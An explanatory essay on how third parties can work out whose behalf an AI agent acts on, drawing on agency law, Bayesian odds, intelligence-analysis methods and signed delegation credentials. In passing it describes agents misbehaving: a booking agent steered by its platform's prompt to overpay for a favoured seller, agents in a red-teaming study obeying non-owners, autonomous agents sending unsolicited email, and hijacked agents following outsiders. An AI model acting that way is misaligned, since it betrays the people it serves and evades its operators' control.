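# How to infer from an AI agent's conduct on whose behalf it acts

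## Who counts as an AI agent's principal

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can act as well as answer. Agents send email, book travel, buy goods, publish code and sometimes break into computer systems. An agent's principal is the party on whose behalf and under whose authority it acts. People who deal with a stranger's agent usually see little beyond what it does, so they have to infer its principal from its conduct.

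In late February 2026, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher of cognitive science at the University of Cambridge, had to infer whom an AI agent was acting for. It had emailed him about a paper he had just published on whether AI models can tell if they are conscious. The writer identified itself as Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model running as an autonomous agent with memory that lasted between sessions. Shevlin did not learn whose agent it was. Most of a month later, according to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, a Stanford student named Alexander Yue came forward on X. Yue had built the agent in 306 lines of code, given it web access, memory and a limited credit balance, and told it to decide for itself what it wanted to do.

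The email was from Yue in the sense that he built the agent and started it. But he did not ask for the email or choose its recipient. Someone who asks "who sent this?" may want to know about the student behind the agent or about the decision to write, and learning about one does not tell them about the other.

### From the request to the act

Several parties shape what an agent does. The model developer trains the language model. The provider hosts the model, answers the agent's calls to it and keeps logs tied to accounts. The developer and provider are often the same company. The operator deploys the agent and configures it by choosing the harness (the software that gives the model its tools, memory and schedule) and writing the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions). The user makes requests of the agent. One person can hold more than one of these roles. For example, Yue was both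 the operator and the only user of his agent.

Planning a holiday, an example from *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), shows how the roles connect. The agent has to compare destinations, plan an itinerary, book flights and rooms, and arrange a visa. Suppose a traveller types such a request into a travel company's app. The company's harness puts the company's system prompt before her words and sends both to the provider. The provider runs the model and returns a plan with a first action. The harness carries out that action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, and the loop repeats. At some point the agent starts sub-agents, which each take part of the work, such as the flights or the hotel. (Kolt notes that AutoGPT, an early agent from 2023, could already do this.) The hotel sub-agent may receive only an instruction that the main agent wrote, not the traveller's own words.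 It then writes to the hotel to ask about a late arrival.

The clerk who reads that message is at the end of a chain of delegation. The traveller granted authority to act, and each link passed some of it on and added something of its own. The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents*, submitted anonymously to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, separates the layers: the trainer supplies the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the host supplies system instructions, the firm that wraps the model in a product adds a prompt, and the user adds hers last. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes the order of precedence that OpenAI published for its models in February 2025: the platform's instructions come first, then those of the developer building on the model, then the user's. Under that order, the traveller's instructions have the lowest priority of the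 three when they conflict.

### The legal definition and its poor fit

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), the standard summary of American common law on agency, defines it as a fiduciary relationship, in which the agent must put the principal's interests first. The relationship arises when the principal assents to the agent's acting "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the agent consents to do so.

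An AI agent can act on someone's behalf and is, up to a point, under someone's control, but it cannot assent. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, make this their first objection to treating software as a legal agent. Somebody builds the program and somebody else often launches it, but the program never agrees to anything. Their second objection is that the law disciplines human agents with the threat of lost pay, damages and prosecution, and a program has no pay to lose. They also find that computer science's usual model of an agent includes only the agent and the person who sets its objective, whereas agency law also protects the third party with whom the agent deals.

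Shevlin and the hotel clerk are third parties. In law, a principal is "unidentified" if the third party knows that there is one but not who it is, and "undisclosed" if the third party does not know that there is one. In *An AI Agent Emailed Me*, Danjou describes a correspondence in which the principal was at first undisclosed. He discussed a code-review product with "Elif", as he might with any founder, until Elif wrote that it was an AI agent operated by Lee, an AI researcher in Arizona. In Shevlin's case, the principal stayed unidentified for weeks.

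If a human agent acts for an unidentified or undisclosed principal, the law lets the third party hold the agent to the contract. An AI agent is software with no assets to seize, so the third party has to find the principal.

How often this matters in practice is debatable. Desai and Riedl think online commerce has already solved most of the problem, since no shop completes a sale without a card or account that somebody vouches for. That seems right for purchases. But in their earlier paper, Riedl and Desai concede that an agent can make promises and negotiate long before any payment system checks who is behind it, and some dealings never reach that stage. They give the example of bots that book restaurant tables to resell them. A restaurant might accept a booking from a regular customer's assistant and refuse the same booking from a reseller's, if it could tell them apart. An agent also needs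 no card to email a philosopher.

The formal legal position, according to a Restatement comment that Kolt quotes, is that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The comment qualifies this with "at present", and Kolt lists scholars on both sides. One proposal treats agency as a matter of degree, so that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as a system becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also cites, replies that the doctrine helps least with highly autonomous systems, because it presumes that the machine bears some responsibility. Kolt uses the concepts of agency law to analyze AI agents but sets aside the doctrine's direct application, and Desai and Riedl also argue by analogy. Below, "principal" is used in this borrowed, functional sense.

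Even so, the legal material shows that the person typing to an AI agent is not always its principal. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could have a discount the airline did not offer. Before a Canadian tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives told people, and even suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this, as Desai and Riedl recount. The chatbot was the airline's, and the customer, though its user, was the third party. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives a similar example with a more capable system. If you tell Alaska Airlines' own agent to find you a seat from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300, you are at best the third party to its dealings, however well it serves you. If you give the same instruction to your own assistant, you are the principal in the functional sense.

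The paper then considers who could be the legal agent when a firm's AI system works for a client, using the example of an imaginary literary agency whose software pitches an author's manuscript to publishers. The software cannot be the firm's sub-agent in law, because a sub-agent must answer personally to the author and put the author's interests ahead of the firm's. The software can do neither reliably while the firm's instructions override the author's. The firm is therefore the agent and is fully responsible for what its software does. It is simpler for a publisher who receives the pitch to work out on whose behalf it is made, since the pitch comes through the firm on behalf of the author.

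### Authority, control and benefit

"On whose behalf" can mean three things in ordinary speech, and with software they separate easily.

It can mean who authorised the agent. Authority reaches further than orders do. Desai and Riedl imagine an employer who tells an assistant at three in the afternoon to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a courier at $150, though others would have charged $100 or $75. The employer never mentioned couriers, yet the choice is probably within the assistant's authority, because the test is what the assistant could reasonably believe the employer wanted. (An agent can also have "apparent" authority, which rests on what the principal's signals lead the third party to believe.)

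An agent's principal can mean whoever controls it, that is, whoever can steer or stop it. This is normally the operator. But in some of the eleven cases in *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which researchers deliberately probed agents for weaknesses, agents complied with people who were not their owners. Control can also lapse without anyone taking it over. Jonathan Zittrain, quoted by Kolt, compares abandoned agents to space junk, launched and then forgotten.

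"Principal" can also mean whoever benefits from the agent's action. An example adapted from Riedl and Desai shows that the party who benefits may be neither the one who authorised the action nor the one who controlled it. A traveller asks a booking agent for a flight under $500. The agent finds the same seat at $425 and at $450 and buys the $450 one, because the platform that runs the agent has a deal with that seller and has written a preference for it into the system prompt. The traveller authorised the purchase, the platform controlled the choice, and the seller received the extra $25. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty, but the traveller has no reason to complain, because the ticket is within her limit and she never saw the cheaper offer.

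The seller receives a passenger's name and a valid card. Both correctly identify the traveller as the person who authorised the purchase, but neither shows who influenced the agent's choice. The purchase would look the same in a variant that Riedl and Desai also consider, where the agent pays more because the seller has pledged to end animal cruelty and the model's training happened to favour such pledges. In that version, the developer influenced the choice without any commercial deal.

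Where the three senses differ, authority determines who the principal is. The overcharged traveller is still the principal of the agent that overcharged her, much as a client of a crooked broker is still the broker's client. An observer has to establish separately who controlled the agent and who profited.

### Five questions

An observer who wants to know "who is behind this agent" may be asking any of the following.

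1. Which model and which harness produced the conduct?
2. Which account did the agent run under, at the model's provider or at another service it used?
3. Which person or organisation stands behind the agent?
4. Did a person direct the act? A directed act is one that somebody specifically told the agent to perform or approved beforehand. An autonomous act is one the agent chose under general instructions.
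5. Whose interests did the act serve?

Attribution links conduct to a model, an account, or a person or organisation, and it is of little use until one knows which. Shevlin knew the model from the first day but the person only a month later. Cameron Berg, a researcher who had published on language models' reports of subjective experience, got an email from "Isabella Cognita". The name was the agent's, and Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* identifies the model as Claude Opus 5, but a commercial model has too many customers for its identity to narrow the search much. An account narrows the search further, but people share accounts, steal them and open them under false names, and a company's account may identify the employer without revealing which employee started the agent.

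Knowing the organisation, in turn, does not show that anybody there ordered the act. AI Village is a public experiment in which the group AI Digest gives models real tools, including a Google Workspace account. Its goal for one December was to "do random acts of kindness", and the agents sent unsolicited notes of appreciation to software developers and educators. One recipient, the programmer Rob Pike, was furious. There was no mystery about whose agents they were, but as emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* tells it, no person had prompted them to send email. (Whether an operator is liable for an act nobody ordered is a separate matter again.)

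The inference also fails in the other direction. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a message whose sender claims to be an autonomous AI agent that had been reading sign-up forms. If the claim is true, it is relevant to the fourth question but not the third, since somebody set the agent up and somebody's account pays for the model.

Who benefits from an agent's conduct is the least reliable guide to who directed it. For example, a traveller may direct her agent to buy a flight, but the agent may do so in a way that serves the seller. A company may also gain when an agent attacks its competitor, even if the company had no part in the attack.

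Not everyone needs all five answers. A firm that only wants a stream of messages to stop may need to identify only the account, because the provider can close it even if nobody learns who opened it. The restaurant with the suspicious booking needs to know who the person is, and the model's name is of little use to it.

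## How much observed conduct can prove

Each of these five questions has many possible answers, and most conduct fits more than one answer. An agent that writes politely, quotes recent papers and posts every four hours could belong to thousands of people. Its habits still carry some information about who runs it, and probability theory can be used to calculate how much.

### Weighing a clue

Bayes' rule describes how a piece of evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false. (A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4.) In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

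odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

The odds before the clue come from the base rate, which is how common the hypothesis is before anyone considers the evidence in the case. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the clue if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival hypothesis is true. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the clue:

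P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Suppose an agent has been pestering a shopkeeper, and 10,000 people run agents that could have done it. At the start, all 10,000 are equally suspect. The agent ends its messages with a numbered list of its own doubts. The shopkeeper learns that 60% of the agents run by one owner, Dana, do this, compared with 2% of everyone else's. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 2, or 30.

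The odds that the agent was Dana's started at 1 to 9,999. This evidence raises them to 30 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.3%. The probability is still low because, if each of the other owners runs one agent, about 200 of those agents have the same habit, and any of them could be the culprit.

More independent clues raise the probability quickly. A second clue with a ratio of 30 brings it to about 8%. With a third, the ratios multiply to 27,000, the odds become 27,000 to 9,999, and the probability is about 73%. Shrinking the list of suspects helps just as much. If another record showed that only five people, including Dana, could have run the agent, the first clue alone would bring her probability to about 88%.

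*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the same reasoning to software that detects break-ins. It starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then imagines a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, about 20 of them caused by intruders. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of the 20, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it never misses an intruder. Axelsson assumed these frequencies and did not measure them, as he acknowledges, but the same arithmetic applies whenever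 culprits are rare.

A trait's rarity among other people's agents usually matters more for identifying an agent's owner than how reliably the suspected owner's agents show it. If 60% of Dana's agents have a habit and 2% of other people's agents do, the likelihood ratio is 30. Raising the 60% to 100% would increase the ratio to 50, while lowering the 2% to 0.2% would increase it to 300.

Some clues have a likelihood ratio so close to 1 that they are almost useless. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined 303 job offers on a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, each with a field for the type of poster. All 99 offers that came through channels meant for software were labelled "human", as were 201 of the 204 that came through the website. A worker who sees this label therefore learns almost nothing about which channel the offer came through. The channel is also an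 imperfect clue to whether the employer is an AI agent, since a person can post through a software channel and a program can operate a website.

### Clues that overlap

The 73% figure for Dana assumes that her three clues are independent, meaning that among other people's agents, those with the first trait are no more likely than the rest to have the second or third. That assumption is risky with AI agents because people often download the same harness and leave its settings alone. One popular template could give thousands of agents the same posting schedule, the same way of storing memories and the same sign-off.

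Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a template is in circulation. Among other people's agents that have the first trait, 20% now have the second, and 20% of the agents with both have the third. Dana's agents show each trait 60% of the time, as before. The first clue still has a ratio of 30, but the other two have a ratio of only 3 each, so the combined ratio is 270 instead of 27,000. The probability that the agent is Dana's falls from 73% to under 3%. In the extreme case, where any agent with one of the traits has the other two, the extra clues add nothing and the probability returns to 0.3%.

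An observer who finds several matching traits should ask whether one ordinary cause could explain them all, because ten traits that come from the same download count as only one piece of evidence.

### When any act could have been ordered

Dana's case depended on knowing two rates, the 60% and the 2%. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that an observer cannot tell from a single act whether a person directed it. Their evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network where people take part only through AI agents they configure.

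Zerhoudi and colleagues assume that each post is either autonomous or directed. They accept that real instructions range from "be helpful" to exact dictation, but reason that if nobody can distinguish the two extremes, nobody can make finer distinctions either. An outsider can see a post's text, its timing, the community where it appeared, and the votes and replies it received, but not the private instructions that the operator gave the agent beforehand. For any post that an agent wrote on its own initiative, some operator could have ordered a post on that topic, in that style, at about that time, and the result could have been identical. They therefore conclude that direction is non-identifiable for a single post, meaning that no amount of observation can settle whether the post was directed without further assumptions. They regard this as a structural limit that better classifiers will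 not remove, though they make a partial exception for an agent that reacts to news faster than a person could write instructions.

They call the claim a conjecture, and their argument supports part of it. If a hidden order could have produced any post, no post can prove with certainty that an agent acted alone. But a post can still be more probable in one case than in the other. A card dealer who cheats can deal any hand an honest dealer can. If he deals himself four aces three times in one evening, the other players have good reason to suspect him, even though an honest shuffle could have produced the same cards.

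The probability of a post, given that somebody directed it, is an average over all the instructions that operators might give:

P(post | directed) = sum over instructions of P(instruction | directed) × P(post | instruction)

Zerhoudi and colleagues show that at least one term in this sum is greater than zero, but the likelihood ratio depends on the whole sum, including how often operators give each instruction.

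Suppose one directed post in 20 advertises a new cryptocurrency and includes somebody's referral code, while one autonomous post in 1,000 does. (These numbers are also invented.) A directed post is then 50 times as likely as an autonomous one to look like this, so an observer who began with even odds should now be about 98% sure that somebody ordered the post. An operator could also have ordered a wistful post about memory, but if few operators do, such a post is some evidence, though weak, that the agent chose the topic itself.

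Direction would be strictly non-identifiable only if the ratio were exactly 1 for every possible post, meaning that operators as a group ordered the same mix of posts that agents would have written anyway. There is no obvious reason to expect this, but the posts alone cannot rule it out, because whatever autonomous agents write, a population of operators could have ordered exactly that. The conjecture therefore holds for an observer who assumes nothing about operators. Observers who make some assumptions about how operators instruct their agents can learn something from a post, and how much they can learn depends on those assumptions.

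The assumptions are mostly guesses at the moment. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human-prompted posts from autonomous ones, had no set of posts of known origin. Without one, nobody can measure how often each kind of post occurs when a human prompted it and when the agent acted autonomously. The study suggests controlled experiments in which the researchers know which agents have human prompts.

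Even the two categories are hard to apply. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), researchers asked Moltbook agents what they post. One described a fixed routine of a current event, a historical precedent, a named thinker's framework (such as Sun Tzu's) and a closing question. If its operator wrote that template, the operator directed the form of every post but perhaps none of the subjects. The posts might look the same if the agent chose the template.

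For an ordinary post, then, the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1, and the practical advice is much the same as that of Zerhoudi and colleagues. A long record can be more informative. If each post had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 in favour of direction, twenty independent posts would give a combined ratio of about 38. But posts by one agent are rarely independent, because the same standing instructions shape all of them.

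Some posts leak traces of an operator's orders, and the absence of such a leak is weak evidence that a post was not directed. Zerhoudi and colleagues treat a leak as a sign of possible direction but hold that its absence proves nothing, which is also an overstatement, though a smaller one. By Bayes' rule, if a leak makes direction more likely, its absence must make direction less likely, if only slightly. Suppose that 25% of directed posts contain a leak and 5% of autonomous ones do. Starting from even odds, a leak raises the probability of direction to 83%, and the absence of one lowers it to 44%.

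### Comparing rival explanations

In a real case, investigators usually have more than two explanations to choose from, and they tend to settle on one too early. Heuer (1999) describes the usual mistake in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which collects articles he wrote for CIA analysts. An analyst picks the answer that seems most likely, finds that the evidence fits it, and stops, without noticing that most of it would fit other answers too.

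Heuer's remedy has eight steps. The analyst lists the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who think differently, and then lists the evidence and arguments for and against each. The analyst puts these into a table, with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, removes evidence that does not help to choose between the hypotheses, and tries to disprove each hypothesis rather than confirm it. The analyst then checks how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items, reports the likelihood of every hypothesis and not just the favourite, and names future observations that would change the judgement.

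The table is the main part of the method. For each cell, the analyst can ask how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis at the top were true, which is the same quantity used in a likelihood ratio. Heuer compares evidence that doesn't help distinguish between hypotheses to a fever, which shows a doctor that the patient is ill but not which illness it is.

The email that Henry Shevlin received shows how the table works. The first two rows below describe the real email, and the last two give invented observations that might have helped him.

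| Observation | An agent choosing its own goals | An agent told to write to researchers | A person posing as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer names its model and calls itself autonomous | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| The email discusses Shevlin's new paper | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Fifty other researchers receive near-identical emails that day | Less expected | Expected | Less expected |
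| Long, detailed replies arrive within seconds, day and night | Expected | Expected | Unlikely |

The two real observations fit all three hypotheses, so they do little to show which is right, however striking the email was. The last row would count heavily against a human impostor but would not help us choose between the other two. Heuer advises analysts to give more weight to evidence against a hypothesis than to evidence for it, because they can easily compile a long list of supporting facts for almost any reasonable explanation.

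He also warns against dropping a hypothesis merely because nobody has found evidence for it. His main example is deception, because evidence of a well-planned deception will be hard to find. For AI agents, the obvious deception is imitation. Suppose that, before any evidence, it is a tenth as likely that somebody set out to imitate Dana's agents as that Dana ran the agent herself. A competent imitator copies all three traits every time, whereas Dana's own agents show all three only about 22% of the time (60% × 60% × 60%). When the shopkeeper adds this hypothesis to the list, the probability that the agent is Dana's falls from 73% to about 55%. Imitation explains the evidence better, and Dana remains the more probable source only because imitation was much less likely to begin with.

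Heuer recommends that analysts who find no evidence for something ask whether they would see such evidence if it were true. In 1998 the American intelligence community reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer argues that analysts should have considered whether India was hiding its preparations, in which case the lack of visible signs meant little. Similarly, a shopkeeper who finds no public link between Dana and the agent has learned little if a careful owner would leave none.

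Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, calls Heuer's work still widely influential. That influence does not show that the method gives right answers, and Heuer promises only a sound process. He suggests, as a rough first ranking, that the hypothesis with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely. An analyst who stops there can leave out the base rate, and would then rank the imitator above Dana. Writing down each hypothesis's base rate before filling in the table is safer.

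### Stating how sure one is

"Probably Dana's agent" could mean a 55% chance to one reader and an 85% chance to another. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, therefore ties such words to probability ranges in its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015). "Likely" or "probable" means 55–80%, "very likely" means 80–95%, and "almost certain" means 95–99%. At 73%, the agent is "likely" Dana's. If the three clues come from one template, there is "almost no chance" (1–5%) that it is.

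The directive distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which is how well founded a judgement is, and forbids analysts to put a degree of likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. The 73% in Dana's case relied on a figure of 2% for how often other people's agents show each trait. If the true figure is 1%, the likelihood rises to 96%, and if it is 4%, the likelihood falls to 25%. A shopkeeper would report the same 73% whether the 2% was a guess or a measurement from a large sample of agents, but only the measurement would justify some confidence in the result.

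In practice the separation has not worked well. National Intelligence University (2024), which uses information up to April 2019, found that most agencies agreed on three confidence levels (high, moderate and low) but not on the criteria for them, and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper also points out that the two scales are not fully separable, since it would be nonsense to predict that one country will almost certainly invade another and then express low confidence in the prediction.

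Private firms use similar language. The security company Sophos generally uses "high confidence" when several sources provide consistent, high-quality reporting, the information has few gaps and there is little potential for deception, though the judgement may still be wrong. Three stylistic habits of an agent would not meet that standard. The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung studied governments' public attributions of cyber operations and found that only a few gave a level of confidence or likelihood.

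The 73% describes what the shopkeeper knows about an event that has already happened. For that reason, some people object to using these terms for attribution at all, as Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* notes. Dana either ran the agent or she didn't, but the shopkeeper still has to decide what to do without knowing which.

### When the evidence is enough to act

How sure one needs to be depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the suspect is responsible. Someone who acts against the suspect risks a false accusation, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, where F is the harm that a false accusation does. Someone who does nothing risks letting a culprit go, with an expected cost of p × M, where M is the harm of a missed one. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

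p > F / (F + M)

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 9/10, or 90%. Dana's 73% falls short.

The action being considered determines both what must be proved and how strong the proof must be. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible, and holds that which one matters depends on the decision at hand. In his hypothetical case, an attack on a Defense Department computer comes from a machine in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84, but George, in Greece, has taken control of it. George belongs to a Russian crime group whose leader recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, and the friend complained about activity at the site that George then attacked.

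The Defense Department can block Karen's machine without knowing any of this. Similarly, blocking an agent requires evidence only about the account or connection it uses, and the block is usually easy to undo. If a wrongful block does a quarter of the harm of leaving a bad agent alone, blocking is justified once the agent is more than 20% likely to be bad. Even so, not every alarm justifies a block. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that hackers are such a small share of users that acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" instead.

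Publicly naming a person is harder to justify. A correction may never reach everyone who read the accusation, so F is large, and 90% may be too low. The inference also has more steps. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure which account an agent used and, if that is right, 80% sure that the account's owner was running the agent. The probability that the owner ran it through that account is then 76%. If the accusation is that the owner ordered the act, and the investigator thinks this is 60% likely if the earlier steps are right, the probability drops to 46%. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, treat a government's choice to name an attacker as a decision with its own trade-offs, and the same applies to a shopkeeper deciding whether to name someone on social media.

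In a lawsuit, the law sets the standard of proof, regardless of how bad each error would be for the claimant. Civil courts in common-law countries generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which is the threshold the formula gives when both errors are equally bad. The law also determines which links the claimant has to prove. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works between states. If a military officer uses official equipment to shut down another country's power grid, his state is responsible even if he had no authorisation. If private hackers do it, the victim generally has to show that the state instructed, directed or controlled them. The report adds that AI systems can operate with little or no human intervention, which obscures the human agency that these rules traditionally require.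 In the example above, the claimant would lose if the law required proof of an order (46%), but could win if it were enough to prove that the defendant ran the agent (76%).

The formula also leaves out the option of gathering more evidence. In Lin's case, investigators can subpoena Karen's internet provider to find out which customer had a particular IP address at the time. For someone who is 46% or 76% sure, those records may be more useful than another look at the agent's behaviour.

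## Checking what the agent says and what credentials it carries

An observer can start by asking the agent whom it acts for. Some agents volunteer an answer, as when Shevlin's correspondent named its model and "Elif" eventually named its operator. Such answers are easy to obtain but also easy to fake, and an agent can be wrong about its principal even if nobody meant to deceive.

A language model cannot look up who deployed it. It has only its training and the text the harness gives it. If the system prompt identifies the agent as working for the Harbour Café, the agent will usually repeat this to anyone who asks, whether or not it is true. A dishonest operator can therefore make an agent misidentify its principal by writing one false sentence. An honest operator can also cause errors, for example by downloading a harness and forgetting to edit its template, which may leave the agent signing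 its messages with the template author's name. A sub-agent may have no information about its principal except what the main agent wrote in its instructions. Even an agent's claim about which model it runs on can be wrong, because a model trained on other chatbots' conversations may have picked up their names.

The strength of a claim as evidence depends on how likely impostors are to make it too. An agent might email a coffee wholesaler, say it buys for the Harbour Café and ask for 40 crates on credit. If 95% of the café's real agents would give the café's name, and 50% of fraudsters would do the same because known customers get credit, the likelihood ratio is only 1.9. An admission that puts the speaker at a disadvantage is stronger evidence. When "Elif" told Danjou that it was an AI agent, he had good reason to believe it, since few human founders would pretend to be software.

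The wholesaler can also check the claim with the café, as long as it calls a number it already has and not one from the agent's email.

### Apparent authority

Courts have long faced the same problem with human agents, and they also look to the principal. Unlike the actual authority in the courier example, apparent authority depends on what the third party believes. Section 2.03 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, requires that the third party reasonably believe the agent has authority and that this belief be "traceable to the principal's manifestations". A manifestation is anything the principal says or does that conveys assent.

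An agent cannot create apparent authority by claiming it. NYSBA (2020), a text on jury charges from the New York State Bar Association, says that an agent can neither obtain nor prove this authority by its own acts. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency* (2025), a model jury instruction for the western United States, says that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". A party claiming apparent agency must show that the alleged principal caused its belief in the agent's authority and that it reasonably relied on that belief to its detriment.

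If the coffee wholesaler has only the agent's emails, it cannot use apparent authority to make the café pay, however convincing the emails were. The café may still owe the money if it really did authorise the order, but the wholesaler needs other evidence of that. (Federal evidence rules in the United States take a similar line on a human agent's out-of-court statements. The court must consider them, but they do not establish the agency by themselves.)

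Now suppose the café's owner had written to the wholesaler in March to say that orders would come from this email address. In May the agent orders four crates, which exceeds the $100 limit the owner had privately set. The café has to pay, because the owner's letter led the wholesaler to believe the agent had authority to place the order, and the wholesaler could not have known about the limit. The café might not have to pay for 40 crates if it normally orders two, because the wholesaler's belief also has to be reasonable.

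These rules apply to AI agents only by analogy, since a computer program cannot be a legal agent (Kleinberger, 2011). The practical advice to look for something the principal did still applies. A letter of authority counts even if the agent delivers it, as long as the principal wrote it. A digital credential serves the same purpose and is much harder to forge.

### How a credential works

Most designs rely on digital signatures. A signer has two linked keys, one private and one public. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot use that key to produce a new one. If anyone alters a message after it is signed, the check fails.

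Take the traveller from the holiday example, who wants her agent to book a hotel in Lisbon.

1. **An identifier.** The operator creates a key pair for the agent and publishes the public key under a unique name, such as an address on the operator's website.
2. **A signed grant.** The traveller logs in to a service that already knows her, such as her bank, and approves the task. The bank signs a record that names her as the principal, identifies the agent and its public key, sets the scope (hotel bookings in Lisbon, $600 in total) and gives an expiry time (Friday at 6 p.m.).
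3. **A signed request.** The agent writes to the hotel, attaches the grant and signs the whole request with its own private key. It includes the time and a number it will never use again, so that someone who copies the message cannot send it a second time.
4. **Verification.** The hotel uses the bank's public key to check the grant, and the agent's public key to check the request. It confirms that the grant has not expired, asks the bank whether the traveller has cancelled it, and compares the request with the scope.

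If all these checks succeed, the hotel knows that someone with the agent's private key sent the request and that the bank vouches for a grant from the traveller's account. If the agent had changed $600 to $6,000, the bank's signature would no longer match.

If the main agent hands the booking to a sub-agent, it signs a second, narrower grant that allows the sub-agent to spend up to $400 within the next hour. The sub-agent sends the hotel both grants along with its own signed request. The hotel checks the chain from the bank to the main agent and from the main agent to the sub-agent. It also checks that the first grant allows delegation and that the second does not exceed it. If the sub-agent tries to book a $450 room, the hotel should refuse, even though the traveller's limit was $600.

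A less careful main agent might give the sub-agent its private key. The hotel then could not tell the two apart, and a leak from the sub-agent would expose the full $600.

Even a properly built chain can allow overspending. If the main agent gives two sub-agents a $400 grant each and they book rooms at different hotels, both hotels see a valid request, but the traveller has spent $800. Neither hotel can detect this from the credentials it received. Someone who sees both transactions, such as the bank, has to enforce the limit on the total.

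### Proposals and standards

Researchers and standards bodies have been working on several parts of this design. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving individual running copies of AI systems identifiers that people dealing with them could look up. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed a scheme for authenticated delegation that extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols people already use to let one app into their account at another. It uses one token for the user, one for the agent and a third that records the user's delegation to the agent.

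The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, found in an October 2025 white paper on agent identity that existing protocols work reasonably well for agents inside a single organisation, but that chains of delegation across several organisations remain difficult. In February 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, invited comments on a plan to apply existing identity standards to agents, but neither the plan nor the white paper is itself a standard.

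Websites can more simply check signed requests from bots. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on these in 2025, called Web Bot Auth. Its approach builds on a 2024 standard for signing web requests. A bot signs each request, and the website looks up the key to check the signature. This can show which company runs the bot, but may not show which customer sent it, so it helps most with the first of the five questions at the start, about the model and harness.

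### What a valid credential leaves open

A valid credential does not settle whether an act was within the agent's authority. A computer can check a price against a limit, but authority usually also depends on the purpose of the instruction. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* gives the example of someone asked to repair a car's brakes, who doesn't need separate authorisation for each turn of the wrench and can probably order the necessary parts, but has no authority to open a research laboratory to develop new brakes. Similarly, a hotel cannot tell from a grant for "hotel bookings in Lisbon, up to $600" whether the traveller would accept a non-refundable room. It may be entitled to treat the booking as hers without knowing whether she wanted it.

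The sender may also have stolen the key. Suppose that one valid request in 1,000 comes from a thief, and that thieves are 50 times as likely as honest customers to ask for the most expensive suite that night. The probability that a thief sent such a request is then about 5%, up from 0.1% for valid requests in general. The signature is valid either way, so the only warning is the sender's conduct. Stolen access to a model causes a related problem, as does a hijacked agent, which follows an outsider's instructions while using its own genuine key.

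The person named in the credential may also be a front. A credential is only as reliable as the checks its issuer made. One issuer might ask for a passport and another for a working email address, and a company's registration papers can be correct without naming its real owner. Desai and Riedl imagine a person who uses software to write 200,000 false political posts and make them seem to come from many different people. Requiring a credential for every account would make this scheme expensive if issuers asked for a passport, but not if they asked only for an email address.

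Finally, a credential shows who granted authority, but not whether that person ordered the particular act or whose interests the act served. The traveller in the earlier example could have had a perfect credential and still overpaid by $25.

### The argument over compulsory identification

The main objection to requiring every agent to carry a credential is privacy. People can now read about a disease, compare divorce lawyers or look for a shelter without giving each website their name. If they send an agent that must identify its principal, every site's operator learns who is interested, and operators who share records can reconstruct most of what someone did that week. People who need anonymity, such as a worker who wants to report an employer, would lose the most.

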